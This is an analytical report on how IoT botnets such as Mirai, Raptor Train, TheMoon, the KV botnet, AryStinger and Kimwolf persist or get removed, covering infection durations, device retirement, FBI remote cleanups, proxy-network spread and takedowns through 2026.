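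Interviews suggest how the quarantined customers removed the malware. Of 60 people who remembered reading the notice, 22 had disconnected a device, 22 had changed a password and 23 had reset something. Only one had updated the firmware, and only one claimed to have thrown the device in the trash. Changing the password protects against this kind of malware as a patch would, and customers can do it without the manufacturer's help. Disconnection counts as retirement only if it is permanent, and the study didn't check whether people later reconnected their devices.

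About a third of the quarantined customers also said they had run antivirus software on a computer, which does not remove malware from a camera. These customers took longer to get rid of Mirai, but 90 percent of them did so within two weeks, often because they had also disconnected something.

None of this explains the customers who got no notice. About 37 percent of their infections showed up only once or twice and were gone within an hour. Çetin and colleagues suggest that a storage drive might be infected with Mirai at a friend's house and then taken home to a safer network. They couldn't rule out that other malware had taken over some of the devices and kept Mirai out, but they thought it unlikely because Mirai remained about as common overall as before. They call the low reinfection rate a mystery.

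The reply about vulnerable devices is therefore only partly right, because most of the cleaned devices probably did leave the pool that Mirai could reach, at least for some weeks. Few seem to have left because they were patched or discarded, so their exit is easy to reverse. For example, a camera behind a freshly reset router may still have its factory password, and it becomes a target again if its owner reopens remote access. The team followed the customers without notice for only five weeks in total, so how many devices later returned to the pool is unknown.

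These rates also may not apply everywhere. Business customers got rid of Mirai more slowly, perhaps because they leave equipment running all the time. About half of the infected cameras and video recorders were still infected after two weeks, compared with a fifth of the routers and storage drives, although that difference could be due to chance. Few providers quarantine customers. Doing so costs them money and angers some customers. Nine of the 76 people interviewed were angry, including some who ran small businesses on a home connection.

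### Raptor Train: short infections for more than four years

The espionage botnet Raptor Train ran on a customized version of Mirai. Black Lotus Labs traced it back to May 2020, and the US government disrupted it in September 2024. Its infections lasted 17 days on average, the figure used in the model earlier, so the botnet had run for about 90 times as long as its average infection.

The operators could break into more than 20 types of device, using both publicly known and unreported flaws. During one campaign in mid-2023, the botnet grew from about 10,000 active devices to over 60,000. Black Lotus Labs noticed that the number of devices rose each time the operators added command servers, which fits the idea that the operators' effort set the size of the botnet. But the relationship was loose. Around 11 servers commanded the mid-2023 peak of 60,000 devices, while as many as 60 servers commanded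 about 30,000 a year later.

*People’s Republic of China-Linked Actors Compromise Routers and IoT Devices* (2024), an advisory by the FBI, the US military's Cyber National Mission Force and the NSA, gave a much higher count of over 260,000 devices in June 2024. The counts may differ because Black Lotus Labs gives an average of devices active at once, while the advisory may include devices that had come and gone over several months. The operators' database held more than 1.2 million records of hijacked devices, or roughly 1,100 for each day since mid-2021. Keeping 260,000 devices infected at once, for 17 days each, would take about 15,000 infections a day. The database therefore fits the smaller count better, unless the same devices were reinfected without getting new records.

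Raptor Train is limited evidence about abandoned hardware because makers were probably still supporting many of the devices, according to an advisory from the FBI, CNMF and NSA. Some ran versions of Linux that had lost support as early as 2016, and others ran current ones. The advisory also lists 89 percent of the devices as having x86 processors, the type found in most PCs. It doesn't explain this figure, which is strange for a botnet of routers and cameras. The pool of infected devices clearly lasted, but owners may have been able to patch much of it.

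The government cleared the malware from the devices but left them vulnerable. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People's Republic of China* describes how the FBI took over the operators' servers and used them to send commands that disabled the malware. The operators flooded the FBI's systems with traffic but failed to stop the operation. The average infection lasted only 17 days, so nearly all of these devices would have dropped out within two months anyway if the operators had stopped adding to the botnet, and seizing the servers probably did more good than cleaning the devices.

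The FBI also arranged for internet providers to notify affected owners in the United States. If those notices resembled the emails in the European experiment, they may have had little effect.

Moobot, a botnet that Russian military intelligence had taken over, ran on routers that still had publicly known factory passwords, the same weakness Mirai had used in 2016. The Justice Department deleted malicious files from the routers and also had their firewalls block remote management until the owners could secure them. The firewall change temporarily kept the unpatched routers from being reinfected, although an owner could undo it.

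Seizing one group's servers didn't deter other groups from using the method. According to TechRadar, security agencies from ten countries warned in a later advisory that most Chinese state-backed hackers now use networks of hijacked routers and other devices.

### The family in 2026

Ten years on, people are still building botnets from Mirai's code. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes one that relays other people's traffic through the devices it infects. The security company Fortinet discovered it and has traced its activity to July 2026. Fortinet found that the malware reuses Mirai's code for flooding websites and adds encrypted communication, password guessing and the traffic relay (analysis republished by ASCII.jp as *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」*, 2026).

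Evooo1Bot shows how a malware family can replace the vulnerable devices it loses to retirement. Fortinet saw it trying ten known flaws, the oldest catalogued in 2007 and the newest in 2025, in an office phone system, several makes of home router and industrial control equipment. If owners retire the last phone systems with the 2007 flaw, the botnet can no longer use that flaw, but its authors can replace it with a newly disclosed one.

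Other Mirai campaigns have targeted hardware that its makers no longer fully support. One targets D-Link's DIR-823X router, which will not be patched, so BeyondMachines' *Mirai Botnet Exploits Critical RCE Flaw in End-of-Life D-Link Routers* tells owners to replace it. VPNCentral's *Hackers target old TP-Link routers in Mirai malware campaign tied to CVE-2023-33538* describes attempted attacks on three TP-Link product lines that no longer get regular support. Retirement is the only permanent fix for these models, although blocking outside access to the router's settings would help in the meantime.

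Large threats of this kind no longer all use Mirai's code, and the botnets have become much bigger. In March 2026, the Justice Department counted more than three million infected devices across Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets.

Malware that survives a restart is a more worrying change for the removal rate. Çetin and colleagues expected cleanup rates to fall once it became common, and recent malware outside the Mirai family is becoming more persistent. ASCII.jp's *DD-WRTルーターの脆弱性を悪用 新型ボットネット「C0XMO」の感染手口とは* (2026) describes a relative of BASHLITE that deletes rival malware and starts itself again if stopped. IntelFusions' *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS* (2026) describes a botnet that survives restarts and spreads through weak passwords and old flaws, including one in a router from 2018. FlyLegit is still small, with about 2,015 active devices in mainland China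 in early September.

If malware like this became the norm, the 66-hour and 17-day infections measured so far would be a poor basis for predicting how long future infections will last. If the average infection lasted a year and devices lasted five years, retirement would account for a fifth of removals, up from about 1 percent in Raptor Train.

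## Discontinued routers: TheMoon and the KV botnet

Many owners of devices in Raptor Train could probably have installed a patch. Victims of TheMoon, a long-running piece of criminal malware, and the KV botnet, which Chinese state hackers used to hide their activity, rarely had that option because most of the infected routers were no longer supported by their manufacturers. Police shut down a business that sold access to old routers of the kind TheMoon infects, and the FBI deleted the KV malware from routers by remote command. The routers stayed in use after both operations.

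### TheMoon's second life

Researchers first found TheMoon on hijacked routers in 2014. According to the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Proxy Services Exploiting End of Life Routers* (2025), the malware needs no password because it exploits a flaw in the router's software. Its command server can make an infected router search for others to infect, so TheMoon spreads partly as a worm.

TheMoon had grown to more than 40,000 devices in 88 countries by early 2024, according to *The darkside of themoon*, a report by Lumen's Black Lotus Labs team. Security researchers had thought until late 2023 that it was more or less finished. Most of the devices were used by Faceless, a residential proxy service that catered to criminals, took only cryptocurrency and never asked customers who they were. In an average week, about 30,000 devices contacted TheMoon's command server and about 23,000 communicated with a Faceless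 server. Many of the infected devices appeared to be past end of support. In March 2024, the operators targeted more than 6,000 Asus routers in under 72 hours.

Lumen also found that about 30 percent of infections in Faceless lasted more than 50 days, while around 15 percent ended within 48 hours. If every device had the same chance of dropping out each day, 30 percent surviving past day 50 would mean an average stay of about 42 days, and only 5 percent of infections would end in the first two days. The real share was three times that, so the removal rate varied a lot between devices, as one would expect if owners' restart habits differ. With a device lifetime of seven and a half years, retirement would account for only about 1.5 percent of removals, much as in Raptor Train.

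One batch of several thousand devices, all on the same provider's network, left Faceless together after 23 days. Lumen doesn't explain why. The provider could have filtered or patched its customers' routers, but several thousand households are unlikely to have thrown theirs out in the same week.

Lumen blocked traffic to the TheMoon and Faceless servers across its own network, but the proxy business seems to have survived. In March 2026 Lumen described a service called Doppelganger as an apparent rebrand of Faceless, which had grown out of an older service called iSocks. Lumen said Doppelganger now gets its devices from different malware, KadNap, which mainly infects Asus routers. The KadNap botnet had about 14,000 devices, according to ITPro's *Thousands of Asus routers are being used to fuel a massive cyber crime spree*.

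### Renting out other people's routers

In May 2025 US prosecutors charged three Russians and a Kazakhstani with running Anyproxy and 5socks, two websites that sold the same kind of access. The Justice Department alleges in *Botnet Dismantled in International Operation, Russian and Kazakhstani Administrators Indicted* that the men infected older wireless routers around the world without the owners' knowledge and sold access to the routers for $9.95 to $110 a month. Investigators believe the men made more than $46 million.

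The slogan on 5socks was "Working since 2004!", which would make the business ten years older than the discovery of TheMoon. A slogan is weak evidence, but if it's true, the operators must have replaced nearly all their hardware. With an average lifetime of seven and a half years and a constant yearly chance of retirement, 6 percent of the routers in use in 2004 would still have been running in 2025. The operators didn't need any particular router to last, because manufacturers kept ending support for newer models.

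The evidence linking these two services to TheMoon is circumstantial but fairly strong. The FBI's public warning about TheMoon describes proxy services on old routers without naming them, and the Justice Department's announcement names the services but not the malware. However, a post reproduced by Infosecurity Magazine shows that the FBI issued a separate notice on Anyproxy and 5socks on the same day as the TheMoon warning. The Record's *Three Russians, one Kazakhstani charged in takedown of Anyproxy and 5socks botnets* reports that the banner that replaced both websites called the police operation "Moonlander".

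Black Lotus Labs, which tracked the botnet for about a year before the seizure, reported that customers paid in cryptocurrency for the internet address of an infected router, which stayed available for 24 hours. The connection had no password, so anyone who found it could use it. The operators told customers whether an address was already on a public blocklist. Popular security tools flagged only about 10 percent of the addresses as malicious.

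The operators advertised more than 7,000 routers. Black Lotus Labs saw about 1,000 a week on average, in more than 80 countries, with over half in the United States. The team believes the real number was lower than advertised, although it can only see traffic that crosses Lumen's network.

A botnet of this size takes little work to maintain. The average router stayed infected for more than a week. A weekly count includes the routers already infected when the week begins and those infected during it, so with average stays of at least seven days, a count of 1,000 implies at most about 70 new infections a day. Black Lotus Labs thinks the operators infected routers through flaws that had been public for years. They had plenty of targets, judging by the count that Tay and colleagues made that same spring.

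### After the seizure

In May 2025 the FBI seized the two domain names, and foreign police seized and disabled the botnet's equipment in their countries. Lumen blocked traffic to the five known command servers, all in Turkey. This evidently closed the two shops, but it's less clear whether it stopped the people accused of running them. Russia and Kazakhstan have no extradition treaties with the United States, as CyberScoop points out, and the Justice Department didn't say where the men were. In July 2025 the department's official case page, *United States v. Alexey Viktorovich Chertkov, et al* (2025), still described them only as charged.

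The FBI mainly advised owners to replace routers that had reached end of life. It advised those who couldn't to turn off remote administration, which lets someone change the router's settings from outside the home, and then restart the router. Cyber Daily lists the models the FBI named as targets: eleven from Linksys, one from Cradlepoint and one from Cisco.

Turning off remote administration is a decent second choice. The FBI said that the routers recently infected by a new TheMoon variant had this feature on, so turning it off should protect a router that stays in use from the malware. The protection lasts only until someone turns the feature back on or resets the router. Restarting the router only removes the malware and doesn't prevent reinfection.

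No one seems to have published a count of these routers since the seizure, so it is unknown how many owners followed the advice. Black Lotus Labs apparently did not expect the routers to disappear soon. It withheld the malware's technical details because the devices were easy to exploit and other criminals could target them again.

### The KV botnet and its spare routers

Volt Typhoon is the security industry's name for a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state. Since mid-2021 it has broken into organizations that run critical infrastructure, and Microsoft judged that it was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. The group routed its traffic through hijacked small-office routers in the same region as its targets so that it would look like ordinary local activity. The KV botnet was one of the networks it used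 for this.

Black Lotus Labs made the botnet public in December 2023 and traced it back to at least February 2022. It had two main parts. The KV cluster carried the hackers' traffic to valuable targets, including an internet provider and a government body in Guam. The JDY cluster scanned the internet for organizations worth attacking. JDY averaged 800 devices a month, all Cisco RV320 and RV325 routers.

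The KV cluster had fewer than 100 infected devices in a typical month. Most were discontinued models, and from late 2022 the majority were Netgear ProSAFE firewalls. The operators appear to have infected them by hand, in sessions of about an hour. The malware was only in memory, so a restart removed it, but Black Lotus Labs saw devices regularly reinfected.

A botnet of this kind has far more devices available than it uses. Lumen's *KV-botnet*, a follow-up report from early 2024, puts the number of ProSAFE devices online worldwide at 6,613. Even if all of the hundred devices usually in the cluster had been ProSAFEs, the operators would have been using 1.5 percent of them.

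### A cleanup that a restart could undo

On December 6, 2023, a magistrate judge in Texas signed the first warrant allowing the FBI to clean the routers remotely. The warrant relied on a rule written with botnets in mind, which lets one judge authorize remote searches of hacked computers in many districts. In the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, an agent writes that the hackers probably chose these Cisco and Netgear routers because the makers had stopped supporting them. The agent adds that owners who don't know about an infection have no reason to restart their routers.

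The warrant covered infected routers in the United States. For 14 days the FBI could use the botnet's own commands to find those routers, and then:

- delete the KV malware
- block the traffic that connected a router to the rest of the botnet
- make any remaining copy of the malware communicate only with itself
- shut down the private tunnel that the hackers used to pass traffic through the router

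The FBI told the court that it would not install software or copy the owners' content, and that it would leave any other malware alone. It had tested the commands on every type of Cisco and Netgear router it had found in the botnet. Owners would hear about the operation afterwards, partly through their internet providers, because an early warning could have tipped off the hackers.

These steps temporarily blocked the KV botnet's connections but did not repair the flaw that had let the hackers in. The FBI had promised the court that its measures would be limited and reversible, and it acknowledged in a companion affidavit that restarting a router would undo them and leave the router open to reinfection. The malware had existed only in the router's working memory, which is erased when the power goes off, and the blocks presumably did too.

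Restarting a router removes the malware or, if the FBI has already cleaned it, the protection, and leaves the router uninfected but vulnerable. Lumen's follow-up report advised owners to restart their routers regularly, which is sensible in general but would have removed the FBI's protection. But that protection would have lasted longest on routers that nobody restarts, which is also where an infection would have lasted longest.

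Remote fixes can be more durable than this. Another court-approved operation modified TP-Link routers that Russian military intelligence had hijacked. The Justice Department said owners could reverse the changes with a factory reset or through the settings pages, but didn't mention a restart. People factory-reset routers much less often than they restart them, so this fix should last longer, though the same aging hardware remains in use.

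The Justice Department announced the KV operation on January 31, 2024. Its *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* puts the scale at hundreds of routers. The department also warns that the cleaned routers "remain vulnerable to future exploitation" and strongly encourages owners to remove and replace them.

### The hackers try to get their routers back

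The operators noticed almost at once. On December 8, two days after the judge signed the warrant, they were active for eight straight hours, followed by ten hours the next day and one hour on December 11. According to Lumen, they contacted 3,045 devices, including 2,158 ProSAFEs. They tried about a third of all the ProSAFEs on the internet in four days to rebuild a cluster that normally had fewer than a hundred members.

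The number they recaptured is uncertain. Lumen found that 630 of the 3,045 had been in contact with the hackers' server on more than one day in December. It calls this a reinfection rate of about 21 percent, but contact doesn't prove infection. The counts are also rough, since Lumen's timeline says the hackers targeted 3,246 addresses on December 9 alone, more than the supposed total.

The rebuilding failed anyway. Lumen blocked the cluster's command servers on December 12, blocked the backup servers in early January, and saw no new ones for the rest of that month. In June 2026 it still considered the KV cluster largely defunct. The FBI and Lumen therefore stopped this part of the botnet for more than two years, even though most of the routers must have been as vulnerable as before. Publicity probably helped, because a network for secret operations loses much of its value when defenders know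 what to look for. The hackers had already paused for about two months in 2023 after governments exposed Volt Typhoon.

The JDY cluster recovered. Lumen suspects that the FBI concentrated on the KV cluster and didn't clean JDY's routers, but JDY still shrank from around 1,500 devices to about 650 by the middle of January 2024, apparently because its operators were busy elsewhere. If they added no devices in those five weeks or so, the average JDY infection lasted about six weeks. (This is a loose estimate. Lumen was also blocking JDY's servers, so some infected routers may simply have dropped out of its view.)

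By June 2026 JDY was back above 1,500 infected devices, according to Lumen's *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation*. It had also spread from two Cisco models to products by at least seven makers, including Ubiquiti, Hikvision and Linksys. Most of the infected devices were in the United States, and most of the addresses they scanned belonged to the US military and associated organizations. Like the later Mirai botnets, JDY no longer depends on how long people keep one particular product.

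News coverage in November 2024 had described a comeback by Volt Typhoon as a whole. The security firm SecurityScorecard reported that the group set up new servers soon after the takedown but saw no traffic on them until September, according to Axios' *China's Volt Typhoon shows signs of returning* (2024). SecurityWeek reported that the revived cluster was called JDYFJ, which fits Lumen's account because "jdyfj" is the label on the certificates that gave JDY its name. The botnet was again using Netgear ProSAFE and Cisco RV320/325 devices, along with some from Mikrotik. Computer Weekly reported that the group was still exploiting old flaws in those Cisco and Netgear models.

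The sometimes cited figure that Volt Typhoon took over 30 percent of Cisco RV320/325 routers in 37 days predates the comeback reported in November 2024. It comes from SecurityScorecard's *Volt Typhoon Compromises 30% of Cisco RV320/325 Devices in 37 Days* (2024), published that January, and the company said only that the group "may have" compromised the devices it observed.

### Servers, infections and hardware

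Seizing servers and domain names ended the Anyproxy and 5socks operation, at least under those names. Remote cleaning ended hundreds of KV infections. Neither retired a single router, so in the terms of the model, both left the vulnerable pool the same size. The FBI understood this perfectly well, which is why it told owners in both cases to buy a new router. (It had no power to make them. Some governments do order the removal of old equipment, but from their own networks rather than from people's homes.)

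If owners replaced their routers only unprompted, it would take decades to stop a botnet as small as the KV cluster. Suppose all 6,613 ProSAFE devices were vulnerable in December 2023 and nobody bought more of them. With an average lifetime of seven and a half years and a constant yearly chance of retirement, about 4,400 would still be in use in December 2026. The number wouldn't fall to 100, which is enough for the cluster's usual needs, for 31 years. With an average lifetime of five years, that would take 21 years.

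Assuming a constant yearly chance of retirement probably makes these waits too long, and some of the devices may have been safe. But a botnet that needs only a hundred routers can outlast one that needs a hundred thousand if both depend on the same shrinking supply. Mass botnets like Mirai would run short of hosts first, while a small espionage network could keep using the last few percent of devices for years.

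### AryStinger and flaws from 2013 and 2016

A botnet discovered in 2026 gives some idea of how long discontinued routers remain useful to attackers. On March 12 the Chinese security company QiAnXin saw unfamiliar malware spreading to old routers. According to QiAnXin XLab's *More Than 4,000 Legacy Routers Compromised by AryStinger* (2026), the malware, AryStinger, had infected at least 4,300 routers by June, and the number was still rising. Its operators use the routers much as JDY's do, to scan for targets before an attack and to disguise where the traffic comes from.

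The infected routers contain a family of Realtek chips that was common from about 2012 to 2015. AryStinger gets into them through two flaws, one in Linksys routers that became public in 2013 and one in D-Link routers that became public in 2016. QiAnXin XLab's breakdown of victims suggests that most infections came through the D-Link flaw, although XLab emphasizes the older one. About three-quarters of the infected routers were a single D-Link model, the DIR-850L, and all the other models XLab could identify were also D-Links. Any Linksys routers must be among the roughly 18 percent it couldn't identify. It is therefore safer to conclude that a flaw can still lead to thousands of infections ten years after it becomes public, though thirteen years is possible.

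This is better evidence than old exploits found in blocked traffic or in a botnet's toolkit, because here the attack worked. The 4,300 is a minimum, since QiAnXin had no way to count the network storage drives that a second version of AryStinger infects through a flaw from 2025.

Under the model, if the last of these routers had been sold in 2015, 11 percent would still be in use in 2026 with an average lifetime of five years, and 23 percent with seven and a half. QiAnXin doesn't discuss whether the victims could have installed a fix, so some of them may have been patchable. Nearly half of the victims were in South Korea and about a third were in China, whose Ministry of State Security had warned the public in May 2026 that spies were getting in through outdated routers.

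Some of the infected routers may be newer than the chip models they use. About 13 percent were D-Link's DIR-818LW, the discontinued model that Wang and colleagues could still buy in 2020. Someone who bought one that year had owned it for only six years when AryStinger appeared, and might reasonably expect it to last a few more.

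## Aisuru and Kimwolf: botnets on cheap TV boxes

AryStinger's routers were once supported products, but many cheap TV boxes are vulnerable on the day the buyer plugs them in, and some are already infected. In the second half of 2025, a botnet called Kimwolf took over about two million devices, mostly TV boxes. Security companies, proxy services and three governments then attacked it in quick succession, so the effect of each measure is unusually well documented.

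### Vulnerable when new

A TV box plugs into a television and streams video from the internet. Most of the boxes in these botnets run Android, Google's operating system. Any manufacturer can use the basic version of Android without Google's certification, which requires security tests and brings built-in malware protection. Krebs on Security (2026) found unofficial boxes selling for $40 to $400 on Amazon, Best Buy, Newegg and Walmart, under many no-name brands. People often buy them to watch pirated video. Krebs on Security's *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?* (2025) describes the Superbox, which costs about $400 and is advertised as offering more than 2,200 streaming and pay-per-view services with no monthly fee.

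Many boxes ship with a debugging tool switched on. Makers use it to configure and test devices in the factory and are supposed to turn it off before sale. Benjamin Brundage, founder of Synthient, a startup that tracks proxy services, bought several of the models most common in Kimwolf and found the tool running on nearly all of them. The tool requires no password, so anyone who can reach the box over a network can take full control of it.

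Other boxes come with unwanted software. Krebs on Security reported on January 8, 2026, that more than a thousand models have residential proxy software installed at the factory. Some require the owner to download an unofficial app store that comes with malware before the box will play anything.

BadBox 2.0 is the largest known botnet of this type. The original BadBox came to light in 2023 and consisted mainly of TV boxes infected before purchase. Investigators disrupted it in 2024 and then discovered BadBox 2.0. According to Krebs on Security's January 26, 2026 account, the FBI issued a warning about BadBox 2.0 in June 2025, and in July Google sued 25 unidentified people over what it called a botnet of more than ten million Android streaming devices used for advertising fraud. If the malware is part of the factory software, a factory reset will presumably restore it.

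No maker seems to have released an update that turns off the debugging tool, so these products are in effect unsupported from the day they are sold.

The boxes have capable hardware despite their poor support. Sellers typically list a four-core ARM processor, one to four gigabytes of memory and eight to 64 gigabytes of storage, though these figures may be inflated for no-name boxes. The X96Q, a common model in Kimwolf, usually has one or two gigabytes of memory. Home routers from the early 2010s often had a single core and 32 to 128 megabytes of memory. A two-gigabyte box has about 30 times the memory of a 64-megabyte router, enough to hold a small AI model. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that Kimwolf's main program is written for 32-bit ARM processors and uses their ability to process several numbers at once to send attack traffic faster.

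### From routers to TV boxes

Kimwolf grew out of Aisuru, a botnet of routers, cameras and video recorders. Researchers at XLab, the Chinese laboratory that later found AryStinger, first saw Aisuru in August 2024, when it attacked the services distributing a popular video game. The botnet became inactive in September after XLab exposed it, then returned under new names in October and November, according to APNIC's *Botnets never die* (2025).

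XLab's *The Most Powerful Ever?* lists the flaws that Aisuru used to spread, three of which date from 2013. The botnet's biggest early gain reportedly came through the server that supplies updates to Totolink routers. An anonymous informant, whom XLab considers credible, said that a member of the group broke into the server in April 2025. Any Totolink router that fetched an update could then be infected, so the owners at risk were those who kept their routers up to date. Aisuru soon passed 100,000 devices. Totolink has since secured the server, but the botnet stayed at around 300,000 devices.

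Aisuru also gained when authorities seized Rapper Bot, a botnet competing for control of the same video recorders, and arrested its alleged leader in August 2025. Chris Formosa of Black Lotus Labs said this helped Aisuru and Kimwolf reach full strength, according to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet’s swift rise to 2M infected devices agitates security researchers*. The recorders were still in use and vulnerable, so removing Rapper Bot left more of them for Aisuru to infect.

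The group moved to TV boxes at about the same time. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* links Aisuru and Kimwolf by a shared signing certificate and a server that was distributing both in December 2025. Black Lotus Labs counted 800,000 devices in Kimwolf by mid-October. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets*, published on January 2, 2026, put the number at more than two million.

Both XLab and Synthient had to allow for home internet addresses that keep changing. Synthient saw about 12 million addresses a week from roughly two million devices, or about six addresses per device. XLab took over one of Kimwolf's command domains and counted a daily peak of 1.83 million addresses on December 4. It considers 1.8 million devices a conservative estimate because it could see only some of the command servers and many people turn off their TV boxes at night.

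Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* estimated that Aisuru doubled to about 500,000 devices in four weeks that autumn. Some of that growth may have been Kimwolf, because XLab found both malware families on the same devices between September and November.

Unlike the original Mirai, Kimwolf survives a restart. XLab found that it installs itself as an Android app that runs whenever the box starts up. Kimwolf infections therefore probably last longer than Mirai's did on cameras and routers, although nobody seems to have measured how long.

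### Getting behind the home router

Earlier worms usually couldn't reach devices behind a home router, which normally drops incoming messages that no device inside the network has requested. That alone kept millions of TV boxes with no password fairly safe.

Residential proxy services removed this protection. They route customers' traffic through software on someone's phone or TV box. That traffic is supposed to reach only the wider internet, but many services did not properly block requests to the home's own network, so anyone who rented the connection could contact the other devices in the house, or the TV box running the proxy software. Kimwolf's operators used this access to infect huge numbers of boxes.

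Kimwolf can enter a home network through a visitor's device. Krebs on Security gives the example of a guest whose phone has an app with hidden proxy software. By the time the guest goes home, the host's TV box and digital photo frame could both be infected.

Kimwolf spread mainly through IPIDEA, a Chinese company that ran what was probably the largest proxy network in the world. Synthient examined the exposed Android devices in IPIDEA's network and found that 67 percent would accept commands without a password. It found about six million vulnerable IP addresses, but home IP addresses change often, so the number of devices could be far lower. Devices were usually infected within minutes of joining the proxy network.

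According to The Hacker News (2026), the security company Infoblox found that nearly a quarter of its cloud customers had looked up a Kimwolf domain since October 1, 2025. A lookup meant Kimwolf had searched the customer's network through a proxy device, such as an employee's phone, but not that it had infected anything there.

### What the boxes were for

Most of Kimwolf's commands were for relaying traffic through the boxes. The operators sold this capacity to proxy services, at one point offering unlimited use for $1,400 a month. Customers used it to commit advertising fraud, break into accounts with stolen passwords, and copy websites in bulk.

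The attacks on websites were less frequent but enormous. Between November 19 and 22, Kimwolf issued 1.7 billion attack commands, which XLab thinks may have been purely for show. On December 9 it took part in an attack of nearly 30 terabits per second, almost 50 times the traffic Mirai sent against Krebs on Security in 2016. Formosa said Minecraft servers were a favorite target.

In XLab's data, 14.6 percent of infected addresses were in Brazil, 12.7 percent in India, 9.6 percent in the United States and 7.2 percent in Argentina. Synthient lists Vietnam first among the countries with significant numbers, followed by Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. Vietnam isn't among XLab's top 15. XLab saw only the boxes that contacted the domain it controlled, which might explain the difference.

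### Blocking the servers

Lumen began blocking traffic to Kimwolf's command servers in early October 2025. By mid-January it had blocked more than 550 servers belonging to Kimwolf and Aisuru, about five a day. The operators restored service within hours, according to Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*. Kimwolf more than doubled in size during this period. The counts don't show whether it would have grown faster without the blocking.

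Unknown parties took down Kimwolf's command domains on December 4 and again on December 10. XLab's daily count fell from 1.83 million to about 200,000. Most of that drop is misleading, because the operators had changed their command servers and their boxes no longer contacted the domain XLab was watching.

At least one takedown briefly left Kimwolf's operators with almost no devices. Brundage watched the botnet return to two million in a couple of days by infecting boxes through IPIDEA again. When a botnet loses its servers, the malware may well stay on the boxes with nobody to command it. In that case, the boxes are still infected and vulnerable, and the operators or anyone else can install a newer version.

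On December 12 the operators began publishing the location of their command servers through Ethereum, a public blockchain that no single company can shut down. On February 3, 2026, Unit 42 found version 7 of the malware, which had a backup channel through the anonymity network Tor. Unit 42 believes the developers added this channel in direct response to the December takedowns.

Version 7 also no longer contained code for finding and infecting other devices, and separate programs did this instead. As with Raptor Train, R0 is therefore of little use for describing this version's growth, which depends on the operators' effort and their access to proxy networks.

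In early February 2026, the operators tried to connect 700,000 infected devices to I2P, a volunteer-run anonymity network that normally has a few tens of thousands of members, and disrupted the network for days. Around the same time, they lost more than 600,000 devices from their botnet through a mistake, Krebs on Security reported on February 11. Brundage attributed the mistake to a falling-out with some of their more competent developers.

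### Closing the route through the proxies

On December 17, 2025, Synthient warned 11 proxy companies that their customers could reach devices inside people's homes. IPIDEA blocked this access by December 28. Another large provider, Oxylabs, told Synthient on December 31 that it had started making changes but had no evidence that Kimwolf had used its network.

This seems to have done more lasting harm to Kimwolf than blocking its servers, because its operators could replace a blocked server in hours but couldn't make IPIDEA reopen its network. Dozens of proxy providers eventually fixed their networks, which helped break Kimwolf into much smaller pieces whose attacks network operators could handle more easily, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026).

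Like an internet provider's filter, the proxy companies' changes block attackers from reaching the box but don't fix it. Debugging is still switched on, so the box is safe only while every proxy service with a device in the home keeps its filter in place. New services could open the same route again.

Kimwolf's operators may have had another way to infect boxes. A former associate gave Krebs on Security a screenshot that appeared to show one of them logged in to the control panel for BadBox 2.0. This access would have let them load Kimwolf onto boxes without going through a proxy company. Krebs on Security was skeptical until it traced two of the panel's other users to companies linked to BadBox 2.0. It isn't clear how much the operators used this access.

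In January 2026, Google took legal action to seize the domains that controlled IPIDEA's proxy devices. It also set Android's built-in protection to act against the company's software. These measures cut the number of devices available to the proxy operators by millions, according to Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026).

The lasting effect was smaller than that suggests. In July, Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledged in *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) that individual networks can appear resilient, because a proxy company that loses its own devices buys capacity from competitors.

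### The operation of March 2026

On March 19, 2026, the United States, Canada and Germany acted together against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. American investigators seized domains, virtual servers and other equipment, while Canadian and German police targeted the people they suspected of running the botnets. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* gives the number of attack commands it attributes to each:

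- Aisuru, more than 200,000
- JackSkid, more than 90,000
- Kimwolf, more than 25,000
- Mossad, more than 1,000

(Kimwolf's figure is hard to square with the 1.7 billion commands XLab recorded in November. The two must be counting different things, perhaps whole attacks in one case and every message about every target in the other.)

The department didn't say in its announcement how many devices the operators still controlled afterwards. Nor did it mention any attempt to remove malware from the boxes, as the FBI had done with the KV botnet's routers. Removal would have been harder here because there were over three million devices worldwide and only hundreds of thousands of them were in the United States.

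In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa whom US prosecutors accuse of being one of Kimwolf's main administrators. CyberScoop reported that he was awaiting extradition. If the charge is right, the arrest may do more to keep Kimwolf small than the seizures did, since its operators had rebuilt after losing servers several times.

### Other botnets on the same boxes

Even before the March operation, several new botnets had copied Kimwolf's way of spreading and were competing for the same devices, Krebs on Security reported on the day of the seizures. One of them, JackSkid, reached into home networks as Kimwolf had.

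Some proxy companies evidently still hadn't closed the route by the summer. On July 2, 2026, Google, the FBI and Lumen acted against NetNut, a large proxy service (researchers also call its network Popa). Google cited reports that attackers had used NetNut to infect home devices with variants of Mirai. In one week of June, Google had seen 316 groups of attackers, both criminals and spies, apparently using NetNut's connections.

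The next big operation targeted a botnet that a manufacturer had allegedly built. On November 2, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) accused Videostrong, a Chinese maker of TV boxes, of building backdoors into its products and selling criminals access to them. Google and its partners had dismantled the botnet the week before. They also took down servers belonging to Videostrong's customers, which Google estimates cut those customers off from at least ten million other infected devices.

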